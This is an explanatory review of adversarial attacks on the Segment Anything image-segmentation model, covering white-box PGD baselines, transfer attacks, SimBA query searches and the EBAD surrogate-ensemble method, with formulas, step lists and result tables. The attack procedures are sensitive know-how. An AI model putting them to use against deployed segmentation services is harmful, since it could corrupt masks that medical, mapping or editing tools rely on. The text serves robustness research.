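# Black-box adversarial attacks on the Segment Anything Model

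## How SAM works and what an attacker without its weights can see

Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in April 2023. It performs image segmentation, the task of deciding which pixels of an image belong to which object. A user gives SAM an image and a prompt, usually a click on an object or a box around it, and SAM returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to that object. The mask does not include a label for the object, such as "dog". Researchers have applied SAM to medical scans, street scenes and photo editing. Meta has since released successors, including SAM 2 and SAM 3.

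Like other neural networks, SAM can produce badly wrong output when an attacker changes an image's pixel values so slightly that a person would barely notice. Such a change is called a perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate which perturbation will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights of the victim (the model under attack) and must find a damaging perturbation some other way. How hard that is depends partly on how SAM turns an image into a mask and partly on how much of that calculation the attacker can see.

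### From a click to a mask

*Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, which consists of an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The image encoder does nearly all the computation. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. SAM first rescales and pads the image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The encoder then reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 numbers in each cell. The encoder does not use the prompt, so a perturbation that corrupts the grid can spoil the mask for any later click.

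The prompt encoder turns a click into a list of 256 numbers, which combine the click's position with a learned code for "on the object" or "not on the object". A box becomes two such lists, one for each of two opposite corners. Kirillov and colleagues also experimented with text prompts, but the code Meta released does not include them.

SAM's mask decoder is a small two-layer transformer in which the prompt and the image grid exchange information in both directions. The decoder then enlarges the grid fourfold in height and width and derives a list of numbers from the prompt. At every location, it multiplies each number by the matching image feature and adds up the products to get a single value. SAM enlarges the resulting grid of values to the size of the picture. Pixels with values above zero form the mask, and the rest are background. After a click on a dog, a pixel on its flank might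 get a value of 8, the grass behind it −10, and a pixel at the edge of an ear 0.3. A small decrease in value would therefore remove the ear pixel from the mask, but not the flank pixel.

One click is often ambiguous, since a click on a shirt may refer to the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM returns three candidate masks for a single click and gives each a quality score, its estimate of how well that mask fits the object. Software built on SAM can then show the mask with the highest score.

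SAM comes in three sizes, named after their image encoders. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) gives the sizes as 91 million parameters for ViT-B, 308 million for ViT-L and 636 million for ViT-H. Kirillov and colleagues used ViT-H by default and found it much more accurate than ViT-B but only slightly more accurate than ViT-L. The three decoders have the same structure but different weights. The survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) treats SAM's original way of processing prompts as the framework underlying many later models.

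### Who lacks the weights of a public model

Meta published SAM under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download the weights and compute with them. The white-box assumption is therefore correct for a product known to run one of the three public versions unchanged. It can fail for a hosted service, such as an online demo, which need not disclose which version it runs. It also fails if a hospital or company has fine-tuned SAM on its own images and kept the result private. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* addresses this case. The victim may also be one of the many variants by other groups, such as MobileSAM, EfficientSAM or HQ-SAM, and the attacker does not know which.

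In each of these cases the attacker still has a model closely related to the victim. This is unusual for black-box attacks, and it makes transfer attacks especially attractive. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then feeds the changed image to the victim. The attack can succeed on the first try, without the attacker seeing any of the victim's output beforehand, but it works only to the extent that the two models share the same weaknesses.

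A query attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends a changed image to the victim model, uses the output to choose the next change, and repeats until the attack succeeds or the query budget (the number of runs allowed per image) runs out. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) call black-box attacks the most versatile type because they work without the weights of a particular version, as long as the attacker can run the model many times. An attacker can also combine the two strategies by creating a perturbation on surrogates and then adjusting it with queries. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separate entries in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

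SAM runs its encoder once per image, and each further click requires only a pass through the decoder, which needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation. This saves work for ordinary users, but a query-based attacker changes the image every time, so every query requires running the encoder again. If the service allows it, the attacker can try several clicks on the same changed image with very little extra computation.

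The attacker may also not know the prompt. *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023) treats the prompt as unknown to a black-box attacker, because the user of an interactive tool can click anywhere. Other work assumes the attacker knows where the user clicks but not the weights. An attack can therefore be black-box with respect to only the weights or only the prompt, and any comparison of results needs to state which assumption each one uses.

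### What a query returns

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. The documentation of tfimm's *Segment Anything*, a TensorFlow version of SAM, lists three possible outputs: binary masks, a quality score for each mask, and per-pixel mask values at about a quarter of the image's height and width.

The per-pixel values are by far the most useful. If a perturbation lowers the values on the dog's flank from 8 to 5, the mask doesn't change, but the attacker knows that the perturbation went in the right direction. The quality score is a weaker guide because it estimates how well a mask fits some object, which may not be the dog. It could stay high if a perturbation made SAM neatly outline the dog's collar instead. Attacks that use either kind of number are called score-based, and attacks that use only the final masks are called decision-based. An attacker would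 probably be limited to decision-based attacks on a web tool that only draws an outline on the picture.

Decision-based attacks on image classifiers are hard because the attacker sees only the predicted label. Until a change to the image flips that label, the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a useless attempt. A mask gives the attacker much more information, because each of its pixels can flip separately. The usual way to summarize those flips in one number is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them.

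An attacker can tell from the masks SAM returns whether a perturbation is working, without seeing the model's weights or confidences. Suppose the original mask of an object has 100 pixels, and after a first perturbation SAM returns a mask of 60 pixels, 50 inside the original mask and 10 outside it. The two masks share 50 pixels and together cover 110, so their IoU is 50/110, or 0.45. The attacker then makes another small change, and the mask loses five more of the object's pixels, which lowers the IoU to 45/110, or 0.41. SAM still segments part of the object, but the attacker can see from the lower IoU that the second change helped, so they keep it and try another.

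Work on semantic segmentation, where a model gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "tree", has used this kind of signal. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2024) guides its search with mIoU, which is IoU averaged over classes or images, and reports that even a random search guided this way lowers mIoU. *SegPAR* (2026) uses the fraction of pixels whose label has changed, arguing that mIoU is too irregular to optimise directly. The choice matters for hiding an object from SAM. Deleting 50 pixels from a 100-pixel mask lowers the IoU to 0.50, while adding 50 stray pixels outside it lowers the IoU only to 0.67. The count of changed pixels is 50 in both cases, although only the deletion hides any of the object.

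The signal registers a change in a pixel only when its value crosses zero. If a perturbation lowers the values across the dog's flank from 8 to 1, the flank is close to dropping out of the mask, but a decision-based attacker sees no change. Early progress tends to show at the edges of the mask, where values are already close to zero. The ranking of the three candidate masks also complicates the signal, because a small change can put "head" above "whole dog" and make the IoU jump for reasons that have little to do with the pixels' values.

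### Perturbation limits and the attacker's goal

An attacker who could change an image without limit could make any model fail, so experiments set a perturbation limit, written ε. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 means that none of these values may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. Common limits range from 2/255 to 16/255, and a method's result at 16/255 is weak evidence of how it would perform at 4/255. *SegPAR* instead limits how many pixels may change, which produces a few altered dots rather than faint noise over the whole image.

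Attackers of SAM also pursue two goals, which are measured differently. An attacker who wants to hide an object tries to make its mask disappear and reports IoU to the original mask, where lower means a stronger attack. An attacker who wants to force a chosen mask, such as the outline of a cow on a picture of a dog, reports IoU to the target mask, where higher means a stronger attack. Zheng and colleagues report IoU to the target mask. Forcing a chosen mask is generally harder because only that mask counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong answer.

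A targeted attack is also harder to guide using masks alone. In an untargeted attack, the IoU with the original mask starts at 1, and any pixel that flips lowers it. If the target mask lies in another part of the image, the IoU with the target starts at 0 and stays there until a pixel inside the target is added to the predicted mask. Until then, the attacker gets no feedback on progress, as when attacking a classifier that returns only labels.

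The IoU with the original mask can be low even when the object is not hidden. If a dog fills a tenth of the picture and SAM responds to a click on it by selecting the whole picture, the IoU is only 0.1, but the mask contains the dog. This is still a failure for a program that needs to separate the dog from its surroundings.

### Attack-SAM: the white-box comparison

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, published the first study of adversarial attacks on SAM within a month of the model's release. Their main attack hides an object by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box method whose usual reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. For an image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$, write $z_i$ for the value SAM computes at pixel $i$. Up to a constant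 factor, the Attack-SAM loss is

$$L(\delta)=\sum_i \big(\max(z_i(x+\delta),\,-10)+10\big)^2 .$$

A pixel on the dog with a value of 6 contributes 16² = 256 to the sum. A pixel at −4 is already background but still contributes 36. A pixel at −15 contributes nothing, because the formula first raises its value to −10. Without that clipping, the attack would needlessly pull pixels that are safely background back up towards the threshold. The target is −10 rather than just under zero because a pixel at −0.1 could easily slip back into the mask. Shen and colleagues note that SAM's background values also tend to lie around −10.

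The attack then runs as follows.

1. Choose a click, run SAM on the clean image and keep the resulting mask for comparison.
2. Run SAM on the current image with the same click and compute the loss from the per-pixel values.
3. Work backwards through the decoder and the encoder to find, for each colour value in the image, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. This is the gradient, and computing it requires the weights.
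4. Move every colour value by a fixed step, 2/255, in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Cut back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original image.
6. Return to step 2, ten times in all.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, one round is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta-\alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

Four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit. The remaining rounds let the attack reverse its changes to pixels that it first pushed the wrong way.

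In the version of the paper dated 2 May 2023, this reduced the mean IoU with the original mask from 1 to 0.0094. The fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and takes a single step, already reduced it to 0.0390. The second figure is perhaps more relevant to attackers without the weights, because it shows how effective a single gradient step can be. An image at SAM's input size has about 3.1 million colour values, and one backward pass gives the attacker a direction in which to change each one. An attacker who tested the values one at a time would need millions of queries to learn as much, and query attacks on SAM have to work with far less information.

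With access to the weights, Zhang and colleagues could also make SAM produce a mask of their choosing. They replaced the single target of −10 with a pattern that was positive inside the desired shape and negative outside it. This produced circles and squares at random positions, shifted and mirrored copies of the original mask, and the outline of a cow on a picture of a dog. The evidence is a set of example pictures, some with stray specks or remnants of the old mask, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

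### Moving the perturbation elsewhere

All of this assumes that the attacker knows both the weights and the click. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the two assumptions separately. When they optimised the perturbation for one click and tested it on another, the mean IoU to the original mask was 0.4234, a much weaker attack. Optimising for 100 clicks at once lowered the IoU to 0.1247, and 400 clicks lowered it to 0.0971. An attacker who has the weights can therefore largely make up for not knowing the prompt with extra computation. *Robust SAM* (2025) presents an attack on both SAM and SAM 2 that transfers better between different types of prompt.

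Not knowing the model was harder to overcome. In their first transfer test, Zhang and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255, but the attack still transferred to the victim model only "to some extent". Large regions such as the ground often lost their masks, while small objects tended to keep theirs. The researchers suggest that this is because small objects have few pixels to perturb, but they did not test this. In the expanded paper, the surrogate was a vision transformer trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Perturbations computed on it removed several of SAM's masks but left many in place.

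Zhang and colleagues concluded that SAM keeps some robustness against black-box attacks, but their evidence is thin. They showed example images without reporting IoU for these tests, and their surrogate was an ImageNet classifier, a poor substitute for SAM because it learned a different task. Weak transfer from that classifier is little evidence of how well attacks built on a smaller SAM would work against a larger one.

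Shen and colleagues measured that case a year later, when they used Attack-SAM as a baseline for their own method. They took 200 images from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM, and marked a region in each that was a third of the image's width and a third of its height. They computed the Attack-SAM perturbation on ViT-B for a click at the centre of the region, then tested it with a click at a random point inside the region. The table gives the mean IoU with the original mask, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

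| Perturbation limit (ε) | White-box: tested on ViT-B | Transfer: tested on ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.56% | 59.58% |
| 4/255 | 10.48% | 48.49% |
| 8/255 | 4.28% | 43.95% |
| 16/255 | 3.69% | 32.47% |

In both columns, the shifted click makes the attack somewhat weaker than in the original setting, so the difference between them comes from the change of model. At 8/255, the surviving overlap is about ten times as large on ViT-H as on ViT-B. Even at 16/255, the attack damages ViT-H less than it damages ViT-B at 2/255. These conditions favour the attacker, because the surrogate and victim share a design, a developer and a training set. But Attack-SAM includes nothing meant to help a perturbation transfer, and Zhang and colleagues state that they were not looking for the strongest possible attack. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore better read as a starting point for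 transfer attacks on SAM than as a measure of how well SAM resists them.

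## Random-direction queries against SAM: the 2024 Warsaw experiment

Jankowski and colleagues at the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology ran the only published test of query attacks on SAM. They compared SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) with two white-box attacks, which use the model's weights. Under SimBA, SAM's masks still overlapped the originals by about two thirds, while the white-box attacks left almost no overlap. The group concluded that SAM resists black-box attacks, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, partly because of how SimBA works.

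### How SimBA searches

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack on image classifiers that return a continuous score, such as "dog, 87%". The attacker tries to lower that score through many small changes to the image. Before starting, the attacker draws up a list of directions, each of which is a pattern of changes to the image's colour values. The simplest list has one direction per colour value, so each step makes one colour of one pixel brighter or darker.

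1. Query the victim with the clean image and note the loss.
2. Pick a random direction that the search has not used yet.
3. Add that direction, multiplied by a fixed step size, to the image and query again. If the loss falls, keep the change and go back to step 2.
4. If the loss does not fall, subtract the direction instead and query once more. Keep this change if it lowers the loss.
5. If neither change helps, drop the direction for good and go back to step 2.
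6. Stop when the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.870 probability of "dog". The attacker raises the red value of one pixel, and the probability becomes 0.871, so they undo the change and lower the red value instead. The probability drops to 0.868, so they keep the change. These small reductions add up over many steps. When the first attempt works, the attacker doesn't need a second query, and Guo and colleagues counted 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average.

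The method assumes that either adding or subtracting a random direction will usually help the attack. Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a single-pixel direction lowered the probability of the correct label in 73% of cases on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

They did better with a second list of directions, taken from the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of cosine waves. A low-frequency wave is a pattern of broad light and dark bands, while a high-frequency wave looks like fine grain. The low-frequency version of SimBA adds or subtracts one broad wave at a time, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and moving to higher ones only when those run out. Of these directions, 98% lowered the probability when either added or subtracted, and the average drop was steeper.

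On ResNet-50, the pixel version changed the label of 98.6% of 1,000 photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries, and the cosine version changed 97.8%, with an average of 1,283. Some difficult images needed far more queries and raised the averages. The median for the cosine version was only 582.

### Why SAM's image size makes the search expensive

SimBA has no perturbation limit of the kind that Attack-SAM uses. What it does offer is a bound on the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The directions are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1, so their contributions combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do. Changing one colour value by 3 and another by 4 gives a length of 5, not 7. If $s$ is the step size and the search has gone through $T$ directions, the perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

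$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le s\sqrt{T},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is $s$, $-s$ or, for a dropped direction, 0. The length therefore grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, and four times as many steps can at most double it. Guo and colleagues used a step of 0.2 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, which is 51 of the usual 255 levels. They capped untargeted attacks at 10,000 steps, which keeps the length at or below 20.

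This slow growth keeps the image close to the original, but it also slows the search, especially on large images. SAM's input has about 3.1 million colour values, compared with about 150,000 for a classifier with the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten thousand steps in the pixel version would change 0.3% of the values in SAM's input.

A rough calculation shows what the attacker loses by not having the gradient. Assume that the loss responds in proportion to small changes. One random direction out of $N$ then captures, on average, at most $1/\sqrt{N}$ of what a step of the same size along the gradient would achieve. Adding up $T$ such steps and comparing them with a single gradient step of the same total length gives

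$$\frac{\text{progress of the random search}}{\text{progress along the gradient}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}} .$$

For 10,000 steps, the ratio is at most 26% on the classifier's image and 6% on SAM's. The cosine version can exceed these limits if low frequencies carry a disproportionate share of the gradient, as they seem to in classifiers. Jankowski and colleagues write that the cosine component also helped against SAM, but they give no figures comparing results with and without it.

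A pixel search that has used every direction once has moved every colour value up or down by one step, whichever lowers the loss. The result is nearly the same as one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which reduced IoU with the original mask to 0.039 in the Attack-SAM experiments. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the FGSM step with one backward pass, whereas SimBA would need roughly 4.7 million queries for its search, or more than five days per image at ten queries a second.

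The cosine version has its own practical problem at this image size, because a wave of length 1 spread over a million pixels is extremely faint. A step of 0.2 changes no pixel by more than about a tenth of a brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so if the attacker uploads those, rounding would erase each step. The victim model would return the same answer as before, SimBA would drop the direction, and the search would never start. Against SAM, the attacker therefore has to choose a much larger step.

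### One hundred people and an inverted mask

Jankowski and colleagues wanted to imitate a user who types a word and expects a mask. The released SAM does not accept text, so they used LangSAM, an open-source program that combines it with a second model, GroundingDINO. GroundingDINO draws a box around whatever matches a word such as "person", and SAM receives the box as its prompt. The researchers hand-picked 100 photographs of single people from SAM's own training set, which they expected to give SAM a slight advantage.

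Attacking GroundingDINO and SAM together could have fooled GroundingDINO without affecting SAM. The group computed the box once, on the clean image, and kept it fixed during the attack, so any change in the mask had to come from SAM. A box is less ambiguous than a click, so the result is weak evidence of how well SimBA would work against SAM prompted with a single click.

The goal was to invert the mask so that SAM would mark everything except the person. This is a targeted attack, and it requires more than hiding the person. If the person fills a quarter of the picture, three quarters of the pixels to flip are in the background. The paper measures success by IoU with the original mask. An IoU near zero means that the person has dropped out of the mask, but an empty mask would score as well as a perfectly inverted one.

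### The two attacks with the weights

The stronger white-box attack is a modified FGSM, applied repeatedly. Let $X$ be the image, $z(X)$ the values that SAM computes for each pixel of the mask, and $Y$ the inverted mask, with 0 on the person and 1 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Each round moves every colour value by one level out of 255:

$$X \leftarrow X-\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X \lVert \sigma(z(X))-Y\rVert_2^2\big).$$

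Because of the squeezing, the attack tends to shrink the mask from its edges inward. After squeezing, a small change barely affects a pixel deep inside the person with a value of 8, but it affects a pixel at the edge with a value of 0.3 about 400 times as strongly. By contrast, Attack-SAM's loss uses the raw values, so pixels far above the threshold contribute most to it.

Jankowski and colleagues also introduced the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), which computes the same kind of gradient but changes only the $k$ pixels where the gradient is largest, by a fixed amount in each round. With $k=1$ it becomes an older method that alters one pixel at a time, and with $k$ equal to the number of pixels it becomes FGSM. They used Optuna, which searches for good settings automatically, to choose $k=2653$ (about 0.25% of the pixels in SAM's input) and a change of 5 levels per round.

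Neither attack had a fixed perturbation limit. The paper reports the size of the changes afterwards, using the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and attacked images and the largest change to any colour value. The square root of the MSE gives a typical change per value. For the modified FGSM it is 3.6 levels, the same as the average distance the paper gives for that attack. The table shows averages over the 100 images.

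| Attack | IoU to original mask, "person" | "human" | "man" | MSE, "person" | Typical change (of 255) | Largest change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified FGSM (white-box) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 13 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| FIGA (white-box) | 1.7% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 7 | 2.6 | 254.2 |
| SimBA (black-box) | 67.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 2,927 | 54 | 226.4 |

With the prompt "person", both white-box attacks destroyed almost the whole mask. FGSM spread a faint change over the entire image. Each round moves a value by one level, so reaching a largest change of 11.6 took at least about 12 rounds on average. FIGA left nearly all of the image unchanged but moved a few values from one end of the scale to the other, which takes at least 51 rounds at 5 levels each. Jankowski and colleagues judged the results of both attacks invisible to the human eye.

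The Warsaw group computed the white-box perturbations for "person" and then tried the same images with "human" and "man". Changing the word can affect SAM only through the box, which GroundingDINO may draw slightly differently. FGSM's damage mostly survived the change, while the IoU under FIGA rose from 1.7% to 19.0%. The group also added random noise to the attacked images. Noise about as large as the FGSM perturbation did not restore the masks, but FIGA's attacks suddenly stopped working. FIGA seems to find a narrow weak spot and FGSM a broad one.

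The group also used the modified FGSM to make SAM draw masks shaped like written words, but on a smaller scale because each picture took many rounds.

### What SimBA achieved

SimBA typically changed pixel values by 54 levels out of 255, fifteen times as much as the modified FGSM, yet on average two thirds of the overlap with the original mask remained. That average could equally mean that SAM lost a third of the person or that it kept the whole person and added background half the person's size. Results also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

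At 54 levels, the attack visibly damages the photograph. SimBA's successful attacks on ResNet-50 typically changed the image by only about 2.6 levels. Some of SAM's errors may therefore come from the damage rather than from the search. Adding random noise of the same size to the clean images and measuring how far the IoU falls would help separate the two, but the paper does not include that control at SimBA's level of distortion.

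Jankowski and colleagues also compared SAM's masks on original and altered street photographs from Multi-weather-city, an existing dataset in which image-generating networks had added bad weather. Snow reduced the mean IoU to 0.87, and night with raindrops on the windscreen reduced it to 0.39. SimBA's 67% lies well within the range produced by these weather changes alone, though the comparison is loose because the attack experiment used different photographs and prompts.

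### Does SAM resist black-box attacks?

The paper's abstract refers to SAM's "resistance to black-box attacks", and its results section reports that both black-box methods, SimBA and EBAD, failed. EBAD, which builds its perturbations on surrogate models, left 96% of the overlap in place. The statement fairly describes these runs, but establishing resistance as a property of SAM would require at least two facts that the paper omits: the query budget and the output that SimBA's loss used.

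Whether a query attack has failed depends on the limits set for it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, counts an attack as failed if it uses up a stated number of queries without succeeding within a stated perturbation size. Jankowski and colleagues state neither limit for SimBA. A failure after 1,000 queries would be unremarkable, because the search could have tested few of SAM's 3.1 million input colour values, but a failure after a million would be a real sign of robustness. The README for their released code lists a notebook with the attacks but gives neither the budget nor the loss.

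The group must have taken steps larger than the original 51 levels or reused directions, because the reported MSE averages 2,927. With 51-level steps and no direction used twice, the MSE cannot exceed 51², or 2,601, even after SimBA has used up every direction. Larger steps are plausible in the cosine version, for the reason given above, but they make it impossible to infer the number of queries from the size of the perturbation.

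The choice of which SAM output to use in the loss matters just as much. SAM's per-pixel values would give SimBA a signal at almost every step. With only the final mask, most steps would flip no pixel, and SimBA would discard those directions. The quality score can fall while the mask still covers the person. SimBA keeps a step only if the loss improves, so the large perturbations show that it improved repeatedly or in big jumps, even though the mask stayed mostly intact. This would fit a loss that doesn't measure damage to the mask, or the inversion goal, which rewards progress on background pixels as much as on the person.

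The two methods also did not get equal effort. The paper describes automatic tuning for FIGA but none for SimBA, which is an old and deliberately simple method. The Warsaw group did not try *Square Attack* (2019), another query attack on classifiers, which changes square-shaped regions instead of single values or waves.

There is also direct evidence that SAM does not resist black-box attacks in general. The paper gives SAM's size as 636 million parameters, which is the ViT-H version. In the transfer test by Shen and colleagues, perturbations computed on ViT-B reduced the IoU on ViT-H to 44% without changing any colour value by more than 8 levels. That test used different photographs and prompted SAM with clicks rather than boxes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But it was clearly a black-box attack, and it did more damage than SimBA with a far smaller change to the image.

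The experiment shows only that SimBA, run with unknown settings, did not find the small perturbations on SAM that gradient-based attacks find easily. Because SimBA had to search 3.1 million values, this is about what one would expect of a model with no special resistance.

### Query attacks since 2024

No later query attack on SAM, SAM 2 or SAM 3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the direct evidence on such attacks still comes from the Warsaw study. Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, write that attacks on SAM-style models commonly rely on surrogates or transferable features. Their own attack uses only queries, but it targets other segmentation models, including SegGPT and Painter.

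Work on the newer SAMs has taken other approaches. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) develops a universal perturbation for SAM 2, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) develops one for SAM 3. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) includes a black-box test, but that test applies a perturbation trained on SAM 3, unchanged, to SAM 3.1.

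A query attack on SAM 3 can at least be measured against a recent white-box result. In *Evaluating Segment Anything Model 3 Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Sokoloff, Rifat and colleagues took 300 traffic signs that SAM 3 had located correctly from the text prompt "traffic sign". Ten steps of PGD made it lose 96.0% of them at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 91.3% at 2/255. They counted a sign as lost when the box around SAM 3's best match had an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, which is a looser standard than wiping out the mask.

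One reason for the gap is that researchers consider queries impractical. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* describes query attacks as needing thousands of interactions with the victim, which makes them slow and easy to notice. This is a real problem if a service watches for repeated, nearly identical uploads. The price is less of an obstacle. When Guo and colleagues ran SimBA against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, they removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls per image. At the price they quote, 5,000 calls cost $7.50.

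In that test, Google's service did not return a probability for every label, so Guo and colleagues built a loss from the highest probability among the three original labels. An attacker facing a hosted SAM would also have to build a loss from whatever the service returned, and the result would depend heavily on how well that loss tracked the mask.

A medical study suggests that SAM's outputs can guide a search if the search is small enough. In *Blackbox Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, Paranjape, Sikder and colleagues (2024) improved SAM's masks without using its weights. They trained a small network to produce a pattern, which they added to each image before passing it to SAM. To train the network, they shifted all of its roughly 100,000 parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and compared the errors in SAM's masks. On photographs of skin lesions,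 this raised the Dice score, an overlap measure similar to IoU, from 0.66 to 0.74. On three other kinds of medical image, the score rose by 0.04 to 0.06.

An attacker could use the same procedure with the sign reversed, to make masks worse. Paranjape and colleagues had advantages that an attacker may lack, including hundreds or thousands of labelled training images and no perturbation limit. SAM's initial masks were already reasonable, so the estimated gradients were small, and the search kept getting stuck until they temporarily raised the learning rate. An attacker who starts from a good mask would probably have the same problem. Access to the weights again made a large difference, since fine-tuning SAM directly brought the score on skin lesions to 0.85.

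## Surrogate ensembles tuned by queries: why EBAD failed on SAM

The other black-box attack that Jankowski and colleagues tried on SAM, EBAD, did even less damage than SimBA. Cai, Tan and Asif designed it to attack object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects, and semantic segmentation models (*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, 2023). It came close to the results of a white-box attack on those models while using no more than 20 queries per image.

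EBAD combines a transfer attack with a query attack. The attacker computes each perturbation on an ensemble of several surrogates and uses queries only to decide how much weight to give each surrogate.

### The two loops

The inner loop is PGD, the white-box method that Attack-SAM uses, run against all the surrogates at once. Let $L_i$ be the loss of surrogate $f_i$, $y^\star$ the output the attacker wants, and $\alpha_i$ the weight on that surrogate. For a given set of weights, PGD looks for the image

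$$x^\star(\alpha)=\arg\min_{x'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,L_i\big(f_i(x'),\,y^\star\big)$$

within the perturbation limit. This takes no queries.

Leaving all the $\alpha_i$ at 1 can work badly. On the detectors that Cai and colleagues used, the loss of YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so PGD mostly attacked YOLOv3. It fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images and Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%. They therefore start from weights that make every surrogate contribute equally:

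$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j}L_j}{N\,L_i}.$$

The outer loop adjusts the weights to suit the victim. The attacker raises one weight by a step $\gamma$, runs PGD again, sends the new image to the victim and records its loss. The attacker then repeats this with the weight lowered by $\gamma$ instead, keeps whichever value gave the lowest loss, and moves on to the next surrogate.

Suppose there are two surrogates, FCN and UPerNet, with losses of 6 and 2 on the clean image. The balancing formula gives FCN a weight of 8/(2 × 6) = 0.67 and UPerNet a weight of 8/(2 × 2) = 2, so each contributes 4 to the sum. With $\gamma$ = 0.2, the attack might begin like this:

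| Query | Weight on FCN | Weight on UPerNet | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.00 | 1.31 |

The attacker keeps 0.47, because this victim evidently has more in common with UPerNet, and then tries 2.20 and 1.80 for UPerNet. Each query uses a whole new perturbation, which may differ from the last at every pixel. Each adjustment takes two queries, so 20 queries allow about ten adjustments, fewer than two for each of six surrogates.

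EBAD needs few queries because it searches over few numbers. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing. With two surrogates, only the ratio of the weights matters. With six, the attacker searches over five numbers, whereas SimBA searches over 3.1 million colour values on SAM. But the attacker can only choose among perturbations that the surrogates produce. If none of those affects the victim, its loss hardly changes between queries, and the attacker can't tell how to adjust the weights in the outer loop.

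EBAD took its outer loop from an earlier attack on classifiers, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), and added the balancing step. As described, EBAD is score-based, so an attacker who saw only SAM's masks would have to replace the victim's loss with something like IoU.

### Results on the models it was built for

For semantic segmentation, Cai and colleagues used up to six surrogates, all built on ResNet50, a convolutional network that extracts image features. The four victims were ResNet50 and deeper ResNet101 versions of PSPNet and DeepLabV3, none of which was in the ensemble. The table shows results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The mIoU here compares the victim's output with the correct labels, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

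| Attack | DeepLabV3, ResNet50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| PGD on one surrogate, no queries | 5.1% | 25.7% |
| EBAD, six surrogates, no queries | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| EBAD, six surrogates, 20 queries | 0.9% | 1.1% |

An attack that used the weights of the ResNet50 version brought it down to 0.6%, so the attacker did almost as well without the weights. The ensemble caused most of the drop before any query. Most of the benefit from the queries came in the first three or four steps.

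Queries mattered much more in the targeted test, where the attacker picked the largest region in the picture, often the road, and tried to make the victim give all of it one unlikely label, such as "building". Against the ResNet101 version of DeepLabV3, an attack using five surrogates relabelled 16% of the region's pixels without queries and 70% with 20 queries. Across the four victims, the share relabelled with 20 queries ranged from 69% to 93%.

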